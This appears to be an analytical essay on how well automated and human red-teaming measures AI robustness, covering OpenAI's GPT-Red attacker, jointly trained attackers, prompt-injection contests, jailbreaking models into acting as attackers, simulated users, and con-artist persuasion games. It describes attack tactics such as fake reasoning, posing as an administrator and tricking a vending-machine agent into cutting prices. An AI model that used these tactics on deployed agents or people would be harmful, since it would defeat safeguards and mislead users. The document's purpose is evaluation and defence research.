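In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues' attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This follows from how the reward works. Suppose the attacker uses approach $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and the approach succeeds with probability $s_i$. Its average reward is

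$$\sum_i \pi_i s_i,$$

which is highest when the attacker always uses the approach with the largest $s_i$. An approach that works 70% of the time earns nothing extra if another works 80% of the time, so training gradually removes it.

A second defender helps if the two have different weaknesses and the attacker can find out which it is facing, but not if the same approach beats both. Suppose posing as an administrator works on defender A 90% of the time and on defender B 10% of the time, while fake reasoning works 40% and 60% of the time. An attacker that always uses the same approach succeeds 50% of the time on average, whichever it picks. An attacker that tests the defender first and then chooses succeeds 75% of the time. Training therefore rewards keeping both approaches and learning to tell the defenders apart.

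Wallace and colleagues found that training an attacker against many defenders worked, especially when the defenders were highly robust to different types of attack. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. These attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders. The defenders also need to keep learning. When only the attacker learned, it improved mainly against the defender it was training on and did worse against others.

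A narrow attacker can still be strong. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against GPT-4.1 alone. Their best one, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, achieved 91% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns, and 82% to 89% against three small open models that it had not been trained against. But when they trained attacker and defender together, the attacks narrowed to a few ways of framing a request, and two methods for preserving variety did not solve the problem. Such an attacker is good at showing that an unprepared target is vulnerable, but its failures against a target that has learned to recognise those few framings are weak evidence that the target can resist other attacks.

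Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested models that had been stopped from refusing by other methods but not trained to attack. A Llama model of this kind achieved 14% of the goals at best. An uncensored version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen achieved 55% over several turns, slightly less than the ordinary version's 60% with the same instructions. Willingness to attack was clearly not enough, at least for models of this size, which is another reason not to apply Panfilov and colleagues' capability curve to an attacker like GPT-Red.

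### How strong is GPT-Red?

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public contest. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack for each scenario without testing it first. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red tended to use the query tool more, but it also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of calls. That comparison is the best evidence for the effect of training, because GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5 and both had the same tool.

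The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Each scenario in the data came with a human-written attack, which Wallace and colleagues removed so that a model could write a new one. The 13% is therefore probably the success rate of individual human attacks, whereas GPT-Red could practise on the target first. If every human attack had a 13% chance of working, at least one of 13 independent attacks would succeed 84% of the time. People would need more tries than that because some scenarios are harder than others, but much of GPT-Red's lead could come from the number of tries.

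Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything. People may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never produces, and a test on ready-made scenarios doesn't measure this ability.

A second test used ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could move between tasks and apply what it had learned on one to the next. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. The test was small, with three runs per attacker, but it suggests that testers can't tell a trained attacker from a prompted one on easy tasks, and that when a prompted attacker stalls, the target may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

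GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did not have full knowledge of the model and software behind the agent, so its position was closer to an outsider's than it had been in training.

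An attacker of this strength can expose weaknesses that fixed tests miss. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, to three decimal places, on the company's older test of known attacks planted in connected apps, but GPT-Red could still break the model.

### Scoring a model with its own training partner

OpenAI built GPT-Red to supply training data as well as test results. It had trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (Wallace and colleagues give both). It then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and tested it with GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, on the contest scenarios, 3.77% of attacks succeeded against Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injections, which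 the user types into the chat.

GPT-Red's success rates of 84% and 4% are calculated differently, so they can't be compared directly to measure the effect of training. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the 4% is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the target, including GPT-Red's rough drafts. An attacker that broke every scenario on its 25th query and then stopped would score 100% on the first measure and 4% on the second.

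The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a sizable number of attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The success rate per query doesn't show how many scenarios those attacks would break, because the successes could be spread evenly or come from a few weak scenarios. Still, the rate fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, which is progress against this attacker.

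The larger problem is that GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red. GPT-Red had finished its own training before it generated the attacks for GPT-5.6, and it had never trained against the new model. It could still adapt during the test, but it had learned to attack by breaking older models. Both facts lower the score, and neither would apply to an outside attacker.

Suppose 60 of 100 scenarios are vulnerable to fake reasoning, 50 to another approach, and 30 to both, so 80 are vulnerable in all. The developer's attacker uses only fake reasoning, and training on its attacks fixes that weakness completely but leaves the other unchanged. The attacker's success rate falls from 60% to zero, but 50 scenarios are still vulnerable, so the true improvement is 30 points rather than 60.

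### How much a training partner flatters its target

OpenAI has not published a test of GPT-5.6 that measures this effect directly, but a smaller study allows an estimate. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used AdvGame, a method they first presented in December 2025, to train an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers it.

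To earn its reward, the attacker has to get the defender to help with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. If the two models' rewards were simple opposites, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. A judge compares two answers at a time, because language models are better at picking the preferable answer than at scoring each one.

Paulus and colleagues tested the defender against the attacker it was trained with and against three attacks that were not used in training. These are the success rates on HarmBench for Qwen2.5 7B.

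| Attack | Original model | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

Paulus and colleagues say the defender's resistance to its own partner is to be expected. More surprisingly, the defender resisted PAIR and TAP slightly better. Both write ordinary language, as the partner does, and the training evidently carried over to them. It carried over much less to GCG's strings of odd tokens, which Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left out of their aims. On Llama 3.1 8B, the partner succeeded 9.7% of the time after training and GCG 24.4%, so a developer who had tested only with the partner would have missed that a known attack could succeed more than twice as often. Even GCG's rate may be too low an estimate, since Paulus and colleagues ran the outside attacks with default settings.

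Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, trains the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The attacker gets a head start, because otherwise the defender quickly learns to deflect its weak early attacks and the attacker can't catch up. On HarmBench, the success rate of ready-made attacks against the defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to play a character without rules, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference.

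Joint training is still a good way to make a model safer. In a variant of AdvGame where the attacker did not learn to jailbreak, one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker did learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues got a more robust defender with a 14-billion-parameter attacker than with a 7-billion-parameter one. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became most robust when the attacker learned alongside them. But as an attacker gets better at making the defender robust, its own success rate becomes a worse guide to how well other attackers would do.

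### Holding things back from training

Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of training to test whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist only the attacks it had seen. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire agentic coding domain, in which the model uses many tools to work on software.

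| Test of GPT-5.6 | New to GPT-5.6 | Not new, or not adaptive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks | These attacks | GPT-Red wrote them; fixed texts | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted |
| Held-out datasets | The tasks and scenarios | GPT-Red wrote the attacks; fixed texts | Same range |
| Agentic coding | The whole domain | GPT-Red wrote the attacks; fixed texts | Same range |
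| Live attack on contest scenarios | The scenarios | GPT-Red is the attacker | Under 4% of queries succeeded |
| Human attacks from the contest | The attacks and their writers | Fixed texts for older models | 100% resisted |

The first three tests rule out simple memorisation. GPT-5.6 had never seen these attacks, and for agentic coding it had seen no injections of that kind, yet it resisted most of them. The tests can't show how well it would resist an attacker that favours other methods, because GPT-Red wrote all the attacks. In the invented case, the model would pass a test on new fake-reasoning attacks in new settings and remain just as vulnerable to the other approach.

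The same attacker's texts succeeded between 11% and almost 50% of the time in the held-out tests, compared with 4% in the live test. The held-out tests used finished attacks that had already worked on another model, while the live figure counts every draft. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguity and noise can keep any model from scoring 100%. But a real adversary who had found a good attack would use it, so the higher figures may be more relevant.

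The human attacks are the only ones in the table that GPT-Red did not write. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The judge had marked one as successful, but a person checked it and found that the judge was wrong. This result is reassuring about that collection, but the attack set is static, and its writers were trying to break earlier models. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted most of the old attacks, but new ones that red-teamers wrote for it were more successful.

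The results for direct injection have the same limits. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of fake-reasoning attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but the attacks came from an attacker that specialised in them, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against this approach. Five of the six direct-injection test sets came from OpenAI's attackers. The sixth was Tensor Trust, a fixed collection of attacks that people wrote in an online game.

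### The scores of the GPT-6 models

OpenAI kept the same approach for its next generation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections per query, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of the direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, also resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Only the indirect test still distinguishes the two models, with Sol failing about 14 times as often as Astra.

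OpenAI also had Astra tested on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests. The attacks came from its contests in early 2026. Their estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra therefore failed about one-eighteenth as often as its predecessor when measured by GPT-Red, but about a third as often when measured by Gray Swan. Part of this difference could come from the counting rules. If the 15 attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%, which differ by a factor of 3.5, still far from 18. Training on GPT-Red's attacks would produce a gap like this, but so would selecting unusually strong attacks for Gray Swan's set. Gray Swan's attacks also predate Astra, so nobody had adapted them to it.

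GPT-Red's age may also matter. OpenAI says the injection tests are the ones it introduced with GPT-5.6. If GPT-Red is still the model built on GPT-5.5, Astra was tested against an attacker from an earlier generation. That could make Astra look more robust than it is, as happened with Gemini 4 Argon.

Training a new attacker against Astra is the natural remedy, but this becomes harder as the target improves. When the target resists 99.79% of queries, the present attacker succeeds about once in 480 attempts. At 99.99%, it would succeed once in 10,000, so it would rarely earn a reward to learn from. Wallace and colleagues' pool of defenders helps because an attacker can learn skills on weaker models and then try them on the strongest.

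OpenAI already tests Astra against jailbreak attackers that it kept out of training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that supplied no training data for Astra. In a separate test, held-out attackers adapt over several turns, and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt in the budget. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from those used in training, and that Astra did better against them than earlier models had. Testing prompt injection the same way, with an adaptive attacker that Astra had never trained against, would show how much of the 99.79% depends on familiarity with GPT-Red.

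## When is an attacker mismatched rather than merely weak?

A weak attacker has the same means as the adversary it stands for but uses them badly, so a tester can improve the test with a better model, more training or more tries. A mismatched attacker differs from that adversary in kind, in ways that extra tries do little to fix. It may refuse part of the job, have more or less access than a real adversary would, rely on only a few tactics, or behave unlike the people it represents.

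A mismatch can also push the result in either direction. Let $V$ again be the share of goals that a real adversary could achieve. If the judge makes no mistakes, the measured rate is

$$\text{ASR}=V-m+u,$$

where $m$ is the share of goals that a real adversary could achieve but the test attacker misses, and $u$ is the share that the test attacker achieves only by means no real adversary has. For a merely weak attacker, $u$ is zero and the test understates the risk. With a mismatched attacker, $u$ can be larger than $m$, and then the test overstates it. The two errors can also cancel, giving a plausible total from an attacker that succeeds and fails on the wrong goals.

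### Attackers that refuse

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for harmful text, and a request to write a jailbreak looks a lot like one. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

Explaining that the work is authorised may not make a model less likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that, among requests from people who defend computer systems, models refused those containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests. Stating that the work was authorised raised the refusal rate, perhaps because the models treated the statement as an attempt to trick them.

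The effect of an attacker's refusals on a stress test depends on how they are spread across goals. Suppose an attacker refuses 85% of the time and gets ten tries per goal. If the refusals are independent, it will write at least one attack for about 80% of the goals. If it always refuses the same 85% of goals, it will attack only the other 15%, and its success rate can't exceed 15% however fragile the target is. Refusals probably cluster on the most harmful goals, which are the ones a developer most needs to test. A tester should therefore publish how many goals the attacker wrote attacks for.

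One way to avoid refusals is to pick an attacker with little safety training. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used models such as Vicuna-13B and Mixtral for this reason, choosing willing attackers over the most capable ones. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from their own attackers before benchmarking them, so that each ability score described the model they actually used.

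A model can still refuse to attack after being modified to remove its refusals. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has one model play both attacker and defender. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25% of the time as the attacker, and a version modified to remove its refusals still refused 7% of the time. The Qwen models refused less than 0.11% of the time. Comparing Llama and Qwen as attackers would therefore partly measure their willingness to attack. The purpose-built attacker in *ADVERSA* also refused at times and drifted from its goal. It was trained on single messages but had to sustain an attack for up to ten rounds.

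Rewarding successful attacks can produce a much larger change. When Bullwinkel and colleagues instructed Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, to attack GPT-4.1, it achieved 0.5% of the HarmBench goals. After reinforcement learning, it achieved 71%. They observed that safety-trained reasoning models often notice that the task is adversarial and censor themselves, or think so long that they lose focus, so they also rewarded reasoning that was concise and stayed committed to the attack. A developer who had used the model without this reinforcement learning would have concluded that GPT-4.1 was almost unbreakable, and the mismatch would have led them to underestimate the risk.

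Removing refusals was not enough for GPT-4o either. A version fine-tuned not to refuse achieved 11.5% of the goals over several turns, and 35.5% when it used the Crescendo method.

### Talking a model into red-teaming

Outsiders can't freely retrain the strongest closed models, but they can try to persuade them. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) had an experienced red-teamer talk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it agreed to help find weaknesses, on the grounds that doing so benefits safety more than it causes harm. They then gave the same conversation to other models, and nearly all of them also agreed to help.

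Two models failed as attackers. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing even after it had agreed. DeepSeek-R1 refused because it misinterpreted its role. Its written reasoning showed that it took the user to be asking it to carry out the harmful request itself. Both would have scored close to zero as attackers, for reasons unrelated to the target.

In each cycle, a recruited model plans an attack, holds a conversation with the target, and reviews the attempt using a verdict from a GPT-4o judge. It can still see its earlier failures when it starts the next cycle. It first tries its own ideas, then eight approaches written by human red-teamers, with up to ten cycles for each.

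On 200 HarmBench goals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 97.5% success rate against GPT-4o, matching expert human red-teamers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a harder target, the best recruited attacker was OpenAI's o3, at 60.5%. No attacker produced a useful attack in its first cycle, so a tester who looked only at first cycles would have missed nearly all of this ability.

The final judge was also o3, with a different prompt, so o3's score as an attacker calls for some caution. Kritz and colleagues did stop letting attackers judge their own success, after early runs in which the attackers rated far too many of their attempts as successful.

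Some models also agreed at first but "regretted" their decision partway through, and the researchers had to bring them back to the task. With o3, this mostly happened after the attack was over, when it no longer mattered much.

Kritz and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they developed the persuasion on one model and reused it on the rest. The project's history supports this. Scale AI, where they did the work, reported in its summary of an earlier version that GPT-4o could not red-team with similar prompting, but the later version lists GPT-4o among the models the researchers recruited.

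Control evaluations depend on the attacker's effort in the same way. In these evaluations, a model plays a deliberately disobedient agent so that developers can test their safeguards.

### Access in two public contests

Human attackers don't usually need persuading to attack, but whoever sets up the test still decides what they may see and interact with. Two large contests run by Gray Swan show how much this matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

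| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Route of attack | Chat or planted text | Planted text only |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its policy | Usually, the agent did something harmful and its answer hid this from the user |

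Both contests hid the models' names and let participants see the agent's response before trying again. Every model failed at least once in each contest.

In the first contest, 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect attacks succeeded. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The direct and indirect attacks did not cover identical scenarios, so the difference in access may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who tested only with an attacker limited to the chat window would probably have underestimated what an attacker able to plant text could do.

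The second contest gave participants more information than most real attackers have. They saw the whole conversation in which their text would appear and knew the exact action the agent had to take. A real attacker might first have to discover an email's ID number or a tool's name. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround some of the models. Both choices raise $u$, so the contest can overstate the risk to a deployed product.

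In another respect the participants had less access than a real attacker might. They could plant only one text in one place and had a single turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Even that seems too strong, because the rates are averages over attempts by people of very mixed skill, and a better attacker with the same access could exceed them.

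Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini in all 37. Requiring participants to hide the attack lowered the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the other conditions in roughly half of those.

The first contest divided successes by user sessions and the second by individual attempts, so the fall from 27.1% to single digits doesn't show progress. Dividing the first contest's 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, compared with 3.2% for the second. Even those figures cover different models, scenarios and definitions of success.

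### A narrow range of tactics

An attacker with suitable access may still keep trying the same kind of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that most automated red-teamers are rewarded for successful attacks, but not explicitly for varied ones. Its method uses a taxonomy of attacks to steer the attacker towards substantially different ones. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier adaptive attackers because the successful attacks they found covered only a limited range of meaning.

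Making the attacker's wording more random doesn't necessarily make its strategies more varied, because it can phrase the same idea in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies, but these mainly affected the choice of individual tokens, and the dominant strategy persisted. They suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used recently.

Running more attempts can make a narrow test look more convincing than it is, because even 10,000 failures with one framing don't rule out a high success rate with another.

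The second contest shows how much the choice of tactic can matter. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and identified the three most successful against agents that used tools, agents that wrote code and agents that operated a screen. Only one strategy was in the top three for more than one kind of agent. Open models were also vulnerable to some strategies that were not among the best overall. Tests with an attacker that knew only one strategy could therefore rank the models by how vulnerable they were to that strategy alone.

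Where an attack comes from matters too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, an easier target, worked on Opus. Attacks collected from easy targets are therefore a poor test of a hard one, even in large numbers.

People and programs tend to miss different attacks. Panfilov and colleagues observe that automated methods don't naturally produce several attacks that people have discovered, including attacks spread over a conversation, requests phrased in the past tense and requests split into pieces. These attacks also transfer well between models. Human red-teamers often fail to find the unnatural strings that programs such as GCG produce.

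One participant in the contest submitted 63 closely related attacks that presented the task as a simulation, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A crowd is more likely to include someone with such an idea, which is consistent with the crowd's lead over a single search run in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

Kritz and colleagues found that recruited models sometimes wrote attacks unlike those of human red-teamers or search programs. One message from o3, for example, combined several tricks with a convincing imitation of a professional. Human-written approaches still helped, most of all against the harder target, so a tester has good reason to use both these and the models' own.

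The difference can also shrink with training. GPT-Red learned to use fake reasoning, which was the contest's most successful strategy. But in GPT-Red's jailbreak training, Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations, a restriction that real attackers don't face.

### Users played by models

In many tests, a model plays a user rather than a hacker. To test how an agent handles a confused or angry customer, for instance, testers usually have another model play the customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were scarce. Two studies from 2026 measured the difference on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent handles tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight. The users were not trying to attack the agent, but a model took the place of a person,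 as it does in attack tests.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

The agent had an easier job with simulated customers than with real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and redirect politely when something went wrong, whereas real customers left details out and complained.

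To measure the likeness on each feature, Zhou and colleagues used the score

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ is the human value. Two equal values score 100. For politeness, GPT-4o scores $100\times 2(15.3)/(49+15.3)$, or about 48, and for short turns it scores about 7. An overall index averages four behavioural scores of this kind with one for how often the agent succeeded and one for how the users rated it. The best simulator reached 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7.

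Stronger models were not reliably better at playing users, unlike the attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study, so a tester can't fix this mismatch just by using a stronger model. Telling the simulator how people behave didn't fix it either. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings. Some features moved closer to the values measured for humans, but the model's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

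Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. Changing only the model that played the user, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. For the comparison with people, they sorted tasks into six levels according to how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, and picked three tasks from each. They then averaged the size of the error over the levels:

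$$\sum_i w_i\,|h_i-s_i|,$$

where $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the success rates with human and simulated users at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. For participants in the United States, the average error was 15.1 percentage points.

Comparing only the overall success rates would miss most of this. The six levels run from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the simulated average is 50% by construction, and the average with American participants was 45.2%. These differ by only about five points because the errors partly cancel. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

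Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. This kind of chance doesn't readily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The average over all the retail tasks was about 68% with the same simulator, so tasks at the 60% level should, if anything, do slightly better on a rerun.

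The simulator also represented speakers of Standard American English more accurately than speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 11.7 points versus 20.3. The agent succeeded less often with the second group as well. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed both differences.

Neither study shows how much a model playing a malicious user differs from a real one, and the error could go in a different direction. A simulated attacker that is too polite might give up too easily, or it might be more persuasive than an impatient person. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking of the agents holds. The same check would suit a stress test if the people in it resemble the users or attackers the developer is worried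 about.

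## What if the attacker is the model being measured, as in persuasion tests?

In τ-bench, a model plays the customer so that testers can measure the agent. Persuasion tests also often use a model in place of a person, but they measure the attacker. The attacker, which researchers call the *persuader*, tries to change someone's mind or get money out of them. A second model, the *persuadee*, plays that person and is part of the measuring equipment.

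In a jailbreak test, a low success rate can mean that the target is tough or that the attacker is weak. A persuasion test measures the attacker instead, so a low rate can mean that the model is unpersuasive or that the persuadee, the model it tries to persuade, is stubborn. A persuadee that is harder to move than real people can make a dangerous persuader look safe. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are less readily persuaded, so a tester who used a newer persuadee each year could see scores fall even if the persuaders were as persuasive as before.

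The score is hardest to interpret when the same model is both persuader and target. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published tests, three of which originally had each model persuade a copy of itself. If a new model argues better but is also harder to convince, the two changes can cancel out and leave the score unchanged.

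### OpenAI's two games

Between September 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published results from two persuasion games in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. GPT-4o played the victim in both.

In MakeMePay, OpenAI instructs the persuader to act as a con artist and manipulate the other player, GPT-4o, into making a payment. GPT-4o is told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each persuader and reported how many ended in a payment and what share of the $100,000 at stake the persuader took.

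In MakeMeSay, the persuader gets a codeword, such as "crate", and has to make GPT-4o say it without arousing suspicion. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess the codeword. The persuader wins if GPT-4o said the word first and then fails to identify it.

The scores below come from the September and December 2024 versions of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* and from three OpenAI cards from early 2025, the *o3-mini System Card*, the *Deep Research System Card* and the *GPT-4.5 System Card*. "Unmitigated" means a version without safety training to refuse. The average payment is calculated from the two columns before it. A dash marks a missing figure.

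| Card | Persuader | Conversations with a payment | Share of money taken | Average payment | MakeMeSay wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | GPT-4o | 1.1% | 0.1% | – | 26.2% |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview, unmitigated | 25.8% | 4.6% | $18 | 49.8% |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | 11.6% | 3.2% | $28 | 49.0% |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 27% | 4% | $15 | – |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini, unmitigated | 79% | 9% | $11 | 73% |
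| Feb 2025 | Deep research | 36% | 21% | $58 | 24% |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 57% | – | – | 72% |

In the payment game, which model is the strongest attacker depends on whether one counts how often it got paid or how much money it took. The unmitigated o3-mini got paid more than twice as often as deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports, but deep research took more than twice as much money. GPT-4.5 got paid often because its strategy was to ask for just two or three dollars. Deep research did slightly worse than GPT-4o at MakeMeSay, so its relative strength differed between the two games even though the victim was the same.

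Refusals also affect the scores. Safety training cut o1-mini's payment rate from 14.8% to 0.7%, which OpenAI attributed mainly to the model refusing to play the con artist. The safety-trained o1 got paid slightly more often than the unmitigated version (27% against 24%), but a three-point gap in 1,000 conversations could easily be chance.

OpenAI warned in December that results might differ slightly from September's because it had started using a newer version of GPT-4o as the victim. The persuaders in the two cards may therefore have faced different victims, even though both were called GPT-4o.

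### Changing the persuadee

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) varied both the persuader and the persuadee. One model chose an action in a morally ambiguous situation, and another tried to change its mind. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choice in almost half of the scenarios, while other models mostly kept theirs. Models differed far more in susceptibility than in their ability to persuade. If that holds in other tests, the choice of persuadee can affect a score more than the choice of persuader, and scores from tests with different persuadees are close to useless for comparing persuaders. Ratings that separate the persuader's strength from the persuadee's susceptibility would help.

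*Persuade Me if You Can*, a framework by Bozdag and colleagues, also treats persuading and being persuaded as separate things to measure. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the persuadee rates its support for a claim on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuader's score is the change divided by the largest change that was possible in that direction. If $b$ is the rating before and $a$ the rating after, an increase scores

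$$\frac{a-b}{5-b}.$$

A move from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, and a move from 4 to 5 scores 1. The division keeps a persuader from losing points because the persuadee already half agreed. But it also gives a full score for moving a sympathetic persuadee by one point, so the persuadee's starting opinions still affect the score.

The persuadee's instructions also matter. In another test, where one model tries to talk another into agreeing to a harmless request, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the persuadee accepted almost everything unless its prompt told it to resist. In a third test, the persuader tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat. The test uses two personas for that person, one easy to persuade and one hard, and ranks 15 persuaders on each. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.30. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) Each persona had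 only 40 conversations per model, so some of that disagreement is noise.

Replacing the persuadee model had a smaller effect. Dementaviciute and colleagues reran two tests with a Claude model in place of GPT-4.1 mini, and the new rankings of the persuaders correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Repeating the tests with the original persuadee gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.72. Changing the persuadee may therefore preserve the persuaders' ranking even when it changes their scores, though this check covered 20 items per test and neither test required deception.

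### Ability and willingness

Persuasion tests can rank models differently even when the persuadee is held fixed. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine tests, including OpenAI's two games, on the same 15 models. GPT-4.1 mini was the persuadee in the seven tests that needed one. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25. The smallest models mostly did poorly across the tests, but among the five strongest models the average correlation was zero.

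Claude Fable 5.1 is a good example of how refusals can distort results. It was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. OpenAI once considered MakeMeSay free of this problem, reasoning that telling a model to play a game breaks no policy.

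A model can also decline without saying so. In one of the manipulation tests, the persuader has to write a paragraph supporting a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead. To a first approximation, the score on such a test is

$$\text{score}=w\,c,$$

where $w$ is the share of attempts in which the model does as asked and $c$ is its success rate in those attempts. When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models. If its corrections never misled anyone, its overall score would be $0.36\times0.91$, or about 33%. A model with the median success rate that complied 88% of the time would score 55% and look like the more dangerous persuader.

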